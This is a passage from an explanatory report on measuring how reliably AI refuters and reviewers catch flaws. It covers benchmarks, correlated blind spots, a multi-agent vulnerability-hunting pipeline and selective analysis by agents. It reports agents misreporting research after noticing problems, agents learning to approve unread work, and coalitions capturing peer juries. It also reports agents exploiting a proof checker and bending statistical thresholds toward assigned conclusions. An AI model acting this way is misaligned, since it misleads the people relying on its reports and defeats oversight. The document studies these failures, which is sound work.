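Zubeldia and colleagues checked the comments on untouched papers and measured the share of each system's objections that were false, which they call the false-positive rate. It was below 10% for most systems and 2.8% for Skepthical in astrophysics. This rate differs from f in the odds formula, which is the share of sound items that the refuter rejects. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false. If each of the three was about a different paper, 20% of the papers received a false objection.

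The false-objection rate is a share of all objections, so it can rise even when a system makes fewer false objections. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 made 12 false objections out of 131 to the untouched machine-learning papers, or 9%. With the detailed instructions, it made 9 out of 69, or 13%. A tester should report the number of false objections and the number of papers as well as the percentage.

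The 106 objections also show that an untouched paper isn't necessarily sound. Skepthical found about seven faults per paper, and the checks rejected very few of those faults. If a harness counted a paper as refuted after any valid objection, it might correctly reject nearly all of these papers. The share of untouched items that a refuter rejects is a good estimate of f only if those items are sound.

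Fox and colleagues needed correct medical notes in which to plant errors. They audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for public collections, and every one disagreed with its transcript in at least one important way, so they repaired the notes first. Correct examples are much easier to find for contest programs, because a tester can start from programs that have passed extensive tests. Zubeldia and colleagues had no such standard for research papers.

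Some kinds of objection are much less reliable than others. The checks rejected 3% of objections about general consistency, but 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning. A harness could therefore accept consistency objections with less scrutiny and require a worked calculation before accepting a mathematical one. However, the program that checked the mathematical objections was Skepthical's own mathematics module, so it might share Skepthical's mistakes and make Skepthical look more accurate than it is.

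### Trading misses for false alarms

A refuter that rejects everything never misses a flaw. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, show how close some models can come to rejecting everything. They drew 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal sound or flawed by the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper, and excluded papers with middling scores.

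Twelve models judged the proposals under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an assessment, while the aggressive prompt told the model to assume a proposal was weak unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong and well justified. The table gives d, f and the factor by which each verdict would change the odds.

| Model and prompt | Flawed proposals rejected (d) | Sound proposals rejected (f) | Survival raises odds of soundness by | Rejection raises odds of a flaw by |
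|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Average of 12, aggressive | 80.1% | 63.8% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, aggressive | 72.2% | 33.6% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, aggressive | 100% | 100% | no survivors | 1 |

On average, the aggressive prompt made survival somewhat better evidence and rejection much worse evidence. It didn't make the models better overall at telling the two kinds of proposal apart. The average difference d − f, which is zero for a refuter that rejects at random, fell from 17.8 to 16.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 25.4 to 38.6. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, which made its verdicts uninformative, although a test that measured only the detection rate would have given it a perfect score.

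The better prompt depends on what happens after the verdict. If a script can easily check each objection, as with contest programs, the harness should use an aggressive refuter and let the script discard the false alarms. If a person has to read every objection, a refuter that rejects 64% of sound proposals will waste a lot of their time, and they may start to ignore it. If surviving proposals go straight to expensive experiments, misses matter more.

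A reviewing system can also move along this trade-off without a change of prompt, by producing many objections and then dropping the doubtful ones. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, a study of AI code review, Kwon (2026) points out that this can make the remaining objections more accurate while hiding the real defects among those dropped, because the final report doesn't mention them. Kwon therefore wants testers to audit what a system drops before they call a run complete.

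In SoundnessBench, the models saw only the plan, while the conference's reviewers had read the whole paper, including its results. To address this weakness, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. The models do seem to approve too many proposals, though only one researcher judged each proposal.

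### Whether planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

The same study gives reason for caution about planted flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures of success with ones from a different field, as if someone planned to test a speech-recognition method on photographs. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original proposals but only 1% of the altered ones.

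Calibrating GPT-5.4 on these planted flaws would suggest that its approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 77, but the factor is only 2.1 on proposals that the conference's reviewers had found weak. The planted flaws were gross mismatches that affected the whole plan, while natural flaws are often gaps in an otherwise competent design.

In one natural case, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both found a weakness in a proposal but gave it too little weight. The proposal claimed that its speech-processing method would need less computing power than rival methods, but the plan included no explicit measure of computing power. GPT-5.4 still rated the proposal highly, and Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that other parts of the plan might cover the gap.

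Subtler planted flaws produce the same behaviour. Ebadian and colleagues describe a model that preferred a flawed plan, in which captions leaked some of the answers, because the plan disclosed the leak. In other cases, models defended a flaw because it was common practice in the field. Subtle planted flaws therefore seem to be better stand-ins for real flaws than obvious ones, because they also test whether the refuter can tell which weaknesses matter. Ebadian and colleagues still expect their results to be too optimistic, since real proposals may have several interacting flaws.

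The mix of flaws also matters. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each type among natural flaws, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the detection rates for those types, then

overall detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Zubeldia and colleagues planted roughly equal numbers of four types of error, and Claude Code with detailed instructions found 61% of those in astrophysics. Nobody knows how common each type is among natural errors, but if 70% were citation errors and the other three types made up 10% each, Claude Code would find about 41%.

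Litvak suggests estimating how many flaws of each type real papers contain by dividing the number reviewers find by the detection rate for that type. If reviewers find 10 flaws of a type that they catch 10% of the time, there are probably about 100. Litvak notes that this fails for types with a detection rate of zero. The method also assumes that reviewers detect natural flaws of each type as often as planted ones, which the SoundnessBench result makes doubtful.

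### Flaws in agents' own research

Agents' work can also have natural flaws in places where testers haven't planted any. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of model and software each carry out 100 research tasks based on published science, from choosing a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report. Experts studied the runs and listed 45 kinds of failure. A judge agent then searched all 800 runs for these failures, reading the code, data and logs as well as the reports.

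In 72.1% of the runs, the judge found that the code did something different from what the report described. A refuter that reads only the report could easily miss such a flaw, because the report itself may be consistent. The tests on psychology, astrophysics and machine-learning papers used errors planted only in the text, so we can learn little from their detection rates about how well refuters catch flaws of this kind. To calibrate a refuter for agents' research, a tester should plant some errors in the code and logs and give the refuter access to both.

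The judge agent has a measured detection rate for natural flaws. On 50 runs labelled by three experts, it found 80.7% of the failures they had marked, and 85.4% of the failures it reported were ones they had marked. A single call to a model that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the marked failures. These rates may be a little high, because the experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the list of failures. They also exclude any flaws the experts missed, a limitation that planting flaws avoids.

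In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent claimed that a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs had beaten a neural network by 22.4%, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

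The harness needed a rule that blocked the report until the agent had either fixed the comparison or withdrawn the claim. Better detection would not have helped there. The exact figure of 82.5% is somewhat uncertain because Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for this group of failures, which human experts found harder to agree on. Fei and colleagues also note that close studies of a few runs, such as Kirgis and colleagues' two 2026 case studies of AI research, can show that a failure happens but not how often.

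### How the measurement itself can fail

Some planted flaws may not be real flaws. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 of their pairs, and from their answers estimate that 86% of the whole collection is valid. In most of the doubtful cases, the checkers agreed that the change altered the experiment but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Doubtful pairs were more common among those that the three strongest baseline models all got wrong, making up 27 of the 79 checked. About a third of the models' apparent failures on those pairs may therefore be faults in the test.

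Matching the refuter's comments to the planted errors can also introduce mistakes. Litvak's AI assistant first tried matching methods that were far too simple. Kwon's first scores, which came from a person, included six claims in four runs that had produced no answer. Kwon replaced this scoring method and tested the new one with its own set of planted errors. The new method rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Because the sample is small, Kwon puts the lower bound on the rejection rate for fabricated claims at 75%.

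Even when every run is scored correctly, a tester can overestimate how much data there is. Kwon compared different ways of running AI reviewers on eight pieces of code with planted defects, repeating each review three times. Reviewers that made two passes found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for reviewers that made one pass. A standard test finds this difference significant (p = 0.017), but it treats the 24 runs as independent, even though they are repeated reviews of the same eight pieces of code.

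The runs were not independent, because a defect that a reviewer found once it usually found again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewing method and piece of code, all three repeats found the defect or all three missed it. Kwon therefore compared the methods on each piece of code as a whole. Two passes did better on five pieces, one pass did better on none, and they tied on three. If the methods were equally good, the probability of five differences all going the same way would be

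2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same kind of correction raised the p-value of a second comparison in the study from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon concludes that the study was too small to detect a difference, not that there was none. More repeats would not have fixed this, and Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 pieces of code.

Chance also affected the results more than the second pass did. Two groups of reviewers received identical first-pass prompts, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. The second pass added three detections in the first group and two in the second, all on one piece of code. Chance may not explain the whole gap between the groups, because Kwon had not confirmed that both used the same model version and settings.

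The same caution applies to Litvak's 71 out of 100. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's detection rate would run from about 61% to 79%. If a judge also filtered out all false alarms, survival would multiply the odds of soundness by between 2.6 and 4.8. But ten errors in the same paper are probably not independent, so the true interval is probably wider. Zubeldia and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole papers instead of single errors to calculate their intervals, which gave 70.6% plus or minus 6.2 points for Skepthical in astrophysics.

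## Why many refuters can agree and be wrong

Adding more refuters can catch flaws that one refuter misses, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same ones. Two refuters are independent if learning that one missed a flaw doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. Their miss rates then multiply, so if each misses 30% of flaws, only 9% get past both.

Refuters can also have a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that they all miss for the same reason. Let b be the share of flaws in the blind spot, and m the share of the remaining flaws that each refuter misses independently. The share that all k refuters miss is

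b + (1 − b) × mᵏ.

Suppose b is 7% and m is 30%, so each refuter alone misses 34.9% of flaws. The table compares the true joint miss rate with the rate you would get by assuming the refuters were fully independent. The last column gives the true factor by which survival multiplies the odds that a claim is sound, if a judge filters out all false alarms.

| Refuters | Flaws that all miss | Same, if fully independent | True factor for survival |
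|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.003% | 14.3 |
| 80 | 7.0% | practically 0% | 14.3 |

Going from ten refuters to eighty gains nothing. Someone who used ten and assumed they were independent would think that a claim's survival had multiplied the odds that it was correct by about 37,000, when the true factor is about 14. A blind spot of 7% is plausible, since every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven of 100 planted errors.

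Refuters may also miss the same flaws because some flaws are harder to find. If each refuter misses 10% of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, it misses 35% overall. Three such refuters together miss 10.9%, compared with 4.3% if their misses were independent, but ten miss only 0.3%. Adding refuters eventually exposes nearly all of these flaws, but it doesn't help with flaws that no refuter can detect. To tell the two situations apart, a tester has to run all the refuters on the same planted flaws and count the flaws that none of them finds.

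Adding refuters also adds false alarms. Suppose any one objection is enough to reject a claim, and each refuter wrongly rejects 10% of sound claims. If their false alarms are independent, three refuters will reject about 27% of sound claims, and eighty will reject nearly all of them.

### Where independence comes from

Models from different companies are trained differently, but much of their training data overlaps. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models both get something wrong, they agree about 60% of the time. The correlation was higher among more capable models.

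Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share a blind spot, because two excellent reviewers would also overlap if both found the real faults. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, so a mixed panel would probably cover more than a panel of only people or only AI reviewers.

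Different models can also disagree widely. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between the models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. But two reviewers could rank papers differently and both overlook the same missing control.

Refuters that start from the same faulty summary can all repeat its fault. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes and checks research papers. The team wrote in one abstract that label noise "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study had run only one linear model. The auditing agent checks sentences against a list of claims, so a sentence that repeats an overly broad claim from the list will pass. On two tasks, the team and a single agent both averaged 1.5 errors per paper, though the team generated about ninety times as much text.

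Refuters can also agree because their incentives favor agreement. In *PROVE* (2026), two agents check each other's work over ten episodes. They may accept work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so they must reject the work. The harness then marks the rejection as wrong because the work was correct. Both agents learn from this feedback to accept work they haven't read. Their acceptance is then not evidence that the work is sound, even when both accept it.

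A refuter that judges claims by its own opinion causes a related problem. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an AI referee that accepts every paper agreeing with its answer and accepts a dissenting paper with probability r, whether or not that paper is right. Suppose the AI is wrong, and 80 of 100 human researchers get the right answer while 20 make the AI's mistake. The referee accepts all 20 mistaken papers and 80r of the correct ones. If r is below 0.25, most accepted papers will be wrong even though most researchers were right. Anyone who counts the published papers will think independent research has confirmed the AI's answer.

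### How Refute-or-Promote filters vulnerability reports

Agarwal tried to build all these differences into one procedure and used it for 31 days to look for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. The claims under test were mostly reports that a piece of software had a vulnerability. A refuter therefore tried to show that the software was safe, and a flawed claim was a false report. In its final form, the procedure works as follows:

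1. At least three agents search separate parts of the code. Each starts with different material, such as past defects or the most heavily edited files, and must explain why its own finding might not be exploitable.
2. In Stage A, one agent argues that the vulnerability is real and two try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning, an arrangement called context isolation.
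3. In Stage B, two agents argue for the finding and three against. One refuter receives everything written so far, another only the claim, and a third, running on a stronger model, a selective summary.
4. In Stage C, agents try the attack on the actual software. They also check whether earlier agents exaggerated its severity, and lowered the score in eight of nine measured cases.
5. In Stage D, a model from a different family, called the cross-model critic, receives a short summary and makes its own critique.

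A person reviews the final reports and can overrule the agents. The refuters rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates (79%). Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and Stage B removed about 42% of the rest. In the two campaigns that used the settled procedure from the start, the refuters rejected 25 of 30 candidates.

The cross-model critic rejected only about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. It was more useful for checking fixes. In one campaign, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs that the agents had missed.

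Outsiders confirmed many of the surviving findings. Four vulnerabilities received identifiers in CVE, the standard catalogue of security flaws. Three were public, and the fourth, a flaw in OpenSSL, was still under embargo when Agarwal wrote. Maintainers also merged eight other security fixes. The C++ committee accepted one correction to its standard, and its editors merged five smaller ones. These outside confirmations are much better evidence than agreement among the agents. The 79% is harder to interpret, because nobody checked how many of the rejected reports were false. Agarwal was also the only operator, changed the rules along the way, and didn't test the procedure with one stage removed, so we can't tell from the results how much each kind of independence contributed.

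### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

The rule requiring a real run came from a failure. An early campaign used more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and reported a "Bleichenbacher padding oracle". An attacker exploits such a flaw by sending altered versions of an encrypted message and watching how the software responds. If it responds differently when the decrypted data has the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the message.

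Ten agents assigned to review the finding, including one on a stronger model, all confirmed it. Agarwal elsewhere writes that all 80-plus agents endorsed it, but the detailed account describes only these ten as dedicated reviewers. Another agent, with a fresh context, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two of them used a wrong key, and the software returned identical values in both, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

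The reviewers had all assumed that correctly formatted data would yield the real key to the message. This is true of the original message, but in the altered ones correctly formatted data yields a wrong key, which then fails a later integrity check, as incorrectly formatted data does. More agents reasoning from the same assumption would have been no more likely to notice the error.

Refuters can also agree on a wrong rejection. In lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, agents found that a size calculation could overflow. Later agents unanimously rejected the finding because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and would have no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overruled them and had another agent search the possible dimensions for a smaller file. It found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw received one of the four CVE identifiers.

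This is the only wrongly rejected finding that Agarwal documents, and it was recovered only because a person decided to look again. Agarwal proposes automatically sending every unanimously rejected finding to a new agent, which would be told to confirm it and would not see the earlier arguments. Nobody has tested this yet, but a tester could plant real vulnerabilities and count how many the refuters reject and how many of those the new agent recovers.

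Agarwal goes a little too far in concluding that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. In the table above, agreement among three refuters is stronger evidence than the opinion of one, although refuters added after that contribute almost nothing. The memorable cases are also those in which unanimous agents were wrong, and Agarwal does not count how often they were right.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

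Yuxiang Wei and colleagues found similar agreement in peer review. Their December 2026 study, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), covered 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight models from different families wrote reviews. In a separate experiment, nine AI adjudicators read reviews and recommended a decision.

For one paper that a conference had rejected, all nine adjudicators recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the conference. Across submissions, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision in 11.2% of cases with AI reviews and 5.8% with human ones. If each adjudicator had decided by coin toss, all nine would have disagreed with the conference only 0.2% of the time, so the adjudicators were far from independent.

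What the adjudicators read probably explains much of this. Together, the eight AI reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified, and an adjudicator that reads only the reviews can't easily weigh a fault that none of them mentions. Letting the reviewing models read one another's reviews moved their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

However, the conference could have been wrong, so the 11.2% isn't an error rate. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that across 36,464 submissions to another conference, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. The comparison also favours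 human reviews, since the conference had used them to reach its decision. The study is good evidence that adjudicators can agree because they share inputs, but weaker evidence about whether the rejected paper deserved to be published.

A panel of AI reviewers could outperform people on average and still share a blind spot. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

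There is also some evidence that a more elaborate panel isn't worth building. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compares three AI reports on each of 44 economics meta-analyses, ranked by usefulness by each paper's own authors. One report came from a single pass by one model, and two came from multi-agent debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. Their answer to the title's question is "Probably not". But the rankings measure usefulness to authors, not the share of flaws found.

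### Juries that a coalition can capture

Refuters can agree by accident, but agents can also coordinate on purpose. Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, simulated 100 agents trying to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. The agents shared a library of proofs, and juries could retract a fraudulent proof and expel the agent responsible.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. In the tested runs with governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

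This stopped working when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the agents. The coalition could take over peer juries, whose members are other agents in the system, and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries were harder to take over.

Bigger juries protect against a coalition that holds a minority of the agents, but not against one that holds half. If a harness draws jurors at random from a large population and decides by majority, a coalition with 30% of the agents controls about 10% of nine-member juries and under 2% of 25-member juries. A coalition with 50% controls half of all juries with an odd number of members, however large they are. Each honest agent that those juries expel increases the coalition's share, which makes the next jury easier to control. Once a coalition holds half of the agents, jury size therefore matters less than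 who chooses the jurors and whether the coalition's members can serve.

### When a run should overrule opinions

The OpenSSL case suggests that evidence from running something should overrule any number of opinions. For a run that shows nothing, this is right only if e, the probability that the run would show nothing even if the vulnerability were real, is smaller than the share of false reports that fall in the refuters' blind spot. Suppose that share is 7%. Surviving any number of refuters then multiplies the odds that a report is true by at most 1/0.07, or about 14, while a run that shows nothing divides the odds by 1/e. If e is 1%, the run divides the odds by 100 and outweighs any number of refuters. If e is 20%, it divides them by only 5, and the refuters' agreement is stronger evidence.

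The OpenSSL test probably met this condition. It checked for the exact difference in responses that the attack needed, and the reviewers' mistaken assumption explains why the responses did not differ. A test on a few arbitrary inputs would have been much weaker evidence.

A run that seems to confirm a claim can also mislead. In Agarwal's campaign on the wolfSSL library, a demonstration appeared to detect a secret leaking from the library, but it had computed the detected value itself. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which used an earlier group of 100 agents on 71 Lean conjectures. tbreak reports that one agent found a hole in a lightweight proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through the remaining problems. Other agents examined the fakes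 and filed complaints, which were correct even though the checker had accepted the fakes. Counting the agents on each side wouldn't settle such a dispute, so the sensible response is to examine the checker and run a better one.

*VeriLoop* (2026) reports that research agents seldom fail by leaving out files and more often produce work that runs cleanly but contains subtle bugs, contradictory numbers or unsupported causal claims. In a test on 16 finished projects, seven of them defective, fixed automatic checks blocked five of the seven, one of them only incidentally. Adding a model to audit each project caught all seven and rejected none of the nine sound ones. The sample is small, and the checks were developed on the same projects where they made those five catches, but the test shows that a model's opinion can still help after everything has run.

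Some claims can't be checked by running a program, such as whether a sentence in the C++ standard says what the committee intended. Agarwal's campaign instead sent 587 test programs to a service that runs several compilers, looked for cases where the compilers disagreed, and treated acceptance by the committee as confirmation. Disagreement between compilers shows that something needs attention, but they could all implement the same misreading.

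In one case, several agents from the same model family confirmed a defect that was actually a deliberate design decision, which the committee had recorded only in a list of changes between drafts. Another agent reading the same text would probably have agreed with them. To refute the claim, an agent needed the list of changes or help from someone involved in the decision. When a claim can't be tested by running something, new information of this kind usually helps more than adding agents.

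Testers should also be slow to conclude that a claim can't be tested by running code. Agarwal attributes part of the OpenSSL mistake to habits carried over from reviewing the C++ standard, where arguing from the text was the only method. The agents kept arguing from the text when reviewing OpenSSL, although they could have compiled the library and tried the attack.

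## How repeated testing and selection produce false survivors

A refuter's detection rate and false-alarm rate describe what happens when it tests one claim once. Agents produce claims so cheaply that testing rarely stops there, and false claims can then survive a good refuter in three ways:

1. An agent submits many different claims, and some of the false ones get through.
2. A proposer resubmits or revises one false claim until a test misses its flaw.
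3. Proposers use the same test set so often that they learn to pass it without being right.

### Many claims tested once

Suppose an agent submits 100 false claims and 10 true ones to a refuter with a detection rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The refuter misses 29 of the false claims and passes 9 of the true ones, so 9 of the 38 survivors are true. The test raises the share of true claims from 9% to 24%, but anyone who sees only the survivors, and not the pool they came from, will probably trust them too much.

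An agent can create such a pool in a few minutes. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code ran all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real relationship, so 0.019 would be fairly good evidence from a single planned test. But ten variables form 45 pairs. If none were related and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low is 1 − 0.981⁴⁵, or 58%.

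Claims tested on the same data also tend to be wrong together. *Data Gluttony* (2025) considers two tests of a true null hypothesis (the assumption that there is nothing to find), each with a 5% chance of a false positive. Both give false positives 0.25% of the time if they use separate datasets, but 5% of the time if they are the same test run on the same data. The expected number of false positives is 0.1 in either case.

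### One claim tested until it survives

The same refuter misses a given false claim 29% of the time. If a proposer submits the claim five times and the misses are independent, the claim has a 1 − 0.71⁵ = 82% chance of surviving at least once. The table shows the results for the 100 false and 10 true claims if each needs to survive only once.

| Submissions allowed | False claims that survive at least once | True claims that survive at least once | Share of survivors that are true |
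|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 90% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 99.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 82% | practically 100% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | practically 100% | 9% |

The test result provides almost no information by the tenth submission. Limiting submissions to two or three prevents the most severe loss of information, although even a second submission makes the result substantially less informative.

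Assuming that repeated tests are independent is pessimistic here. In Kwon's study of code review, a reviewer that found a defect once usually found it again, so resubmitting an unchanged claim should improve its chance of surviving less than the table suggests. If the refuter always catches some flaws and always misses others, resubmitting doesn't improve that chance at all. Revising the claim is more dangerous, because each version gives the refuter a different text to search, and the proposer can use earlier objections to decide what to change. Some revisions fix the flaw, but others only make it harder to see.

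The damage comes from counting only the successful attempt. Suppose the same refuter runs the same five tests, but the harness records them all and accepts a claim only if it survives every one. With independent errors, 0.2 false claims and 5.9 true ones would survive on average, so 97% of the survivors would be true. This strict rule rejects about four of the ten true claims, but a reader with the full record can choose a milder one. If only one survival is reported, the reader can't tell whether there were other attempts.

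### Two agents and one health survey

A proposer can also search before it submits anything, by trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. In April 2026, Fa and Culjak let two agents do this. Agent A had to link vitamin D to lower depression, and Agent B had to find no link. The table gives the change in depression score, which runs from 0 to 27, for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. Agent B reported its result per nanomole, so the table multiplies its figures by ten.

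| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| p-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |
| Survey weights requested | Yes | No |
| Adjustments requested | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, weight, smoking, season | Age and sex, optionally ethnicity |

The agents drew opposite conclusions, but their estimates are compatible. Agent B's interval contains Agent A's estimate, so Agent B did not find good evidence for or against a link. The link Agent A found is also tiny. Someone with 50 nanomoles more would score about 0.2 points lower.

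The last two rows come from the prompts. The prompts also told each agent to try one more defensible analysis if the first gave the wrong answer, and to report both. Much of the difference therefore came from the instructions. The experiment doesn't show how far an agent would drift if it chose its own methods.

Fa and Culjak argue for judging such claims by attempts to break them, because reanalysing data differs from rewriting software. An agent that rewrites a program can run the new version and discard it if it fails, so each round removes wrong answers. When an agent reanalyses a fixed dataset, each round mostly adds another analysis to choose from. Fa and Culjak would therefore treat an agent's finding from observational data as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They would also require every such finding to come with the agent's best attempts to refute it, including checks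 for confounding, biased selection, measurement error and arbitrary choices of method.

### Choosing among a hundred analyses

A larger experiment supports their concern, although no agent in it was told what to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) took four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short statement of one belief and another 20 the opposing belief, and told all 40 to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

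The agents' reports leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. It was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. Given almost the same slightly negative estimate, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated it as a finding, while one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real link to welfare attitudes, a smaller gap remained.

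A refuter that read only the final reports would have found little to object to. A different model checked a summary of each of the 160 analyses for major errors and passed 137 (86%). Human reviewers judged 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them, though the reviewers agreed with one another only weakly.

Other experiments found that belief alone matters less. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told it was implausible and agents told to search hard for support. That gap remained among runs that passed an audit. The auditor read the whole record of each run and excluded 57% of the runs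 with the strongest instruction to find support, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. Access to the full record therefore probably helps a refuter a good deal, though it doesn't remove the effect of the instructions.

An agent can also keep its analysis the same but change how it judges the hypothesis. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to pick, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates, which the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. The intervals overlapped, so the instruction may have had no effect on the estimates. But Claude Code changed its verdict on the hypothesis, and in one run it relaxed the significance threshold to accept p = 0.10. Codex more often used a rule that accepted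 the hypothesis if either of two measures supported it. Specifying in advance which results would falsify the hypothesis would have ruled out both the relaxed threshold and the either-measure rule.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect selection from the outside. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the share of analyses at least as far out on the same side.

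To estimate it for the immigration question, they pooled 4,392 agent analyses that had passed review, at a cost of about $100, and compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this pool. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

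This is reasonable evidence that the human teams reported selectively. For a single claim, a low m-value is a reason to ask how the proposer chose the analysis. It doesn't refute the claim, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a serious confounder. The value also depends on which analyses the agents tried. Rebuilding the pool with Codex gave the same classification for 93% of the human results, which is reassuring, but both models could tend to choose the same analyses.

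### E-values

Ordinary p-values aren't valid when a tester keeps running tests until one is significant. Someone who runs up to five independent tests of a true null hypothesis, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has a 23% chance of a false positive. Vaccaro lists this practice, called optional stopping, among the habits that researchers have carried over from studies of people to experiments with AI agents.

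An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid when testers decide as they go whether to run another test. It is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds, and multiplying e-values from successive tests is like putting all the winnings into the next bet. If the null is true, nobody can expect to profit, even by reinvesting this way and quitting at a favourable moment.

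Under the null, the product averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. In general, the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality extends this guarantee to the whole sequence of tests, so a tester may check the product after every test and stop as soon as it is large enough.

A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

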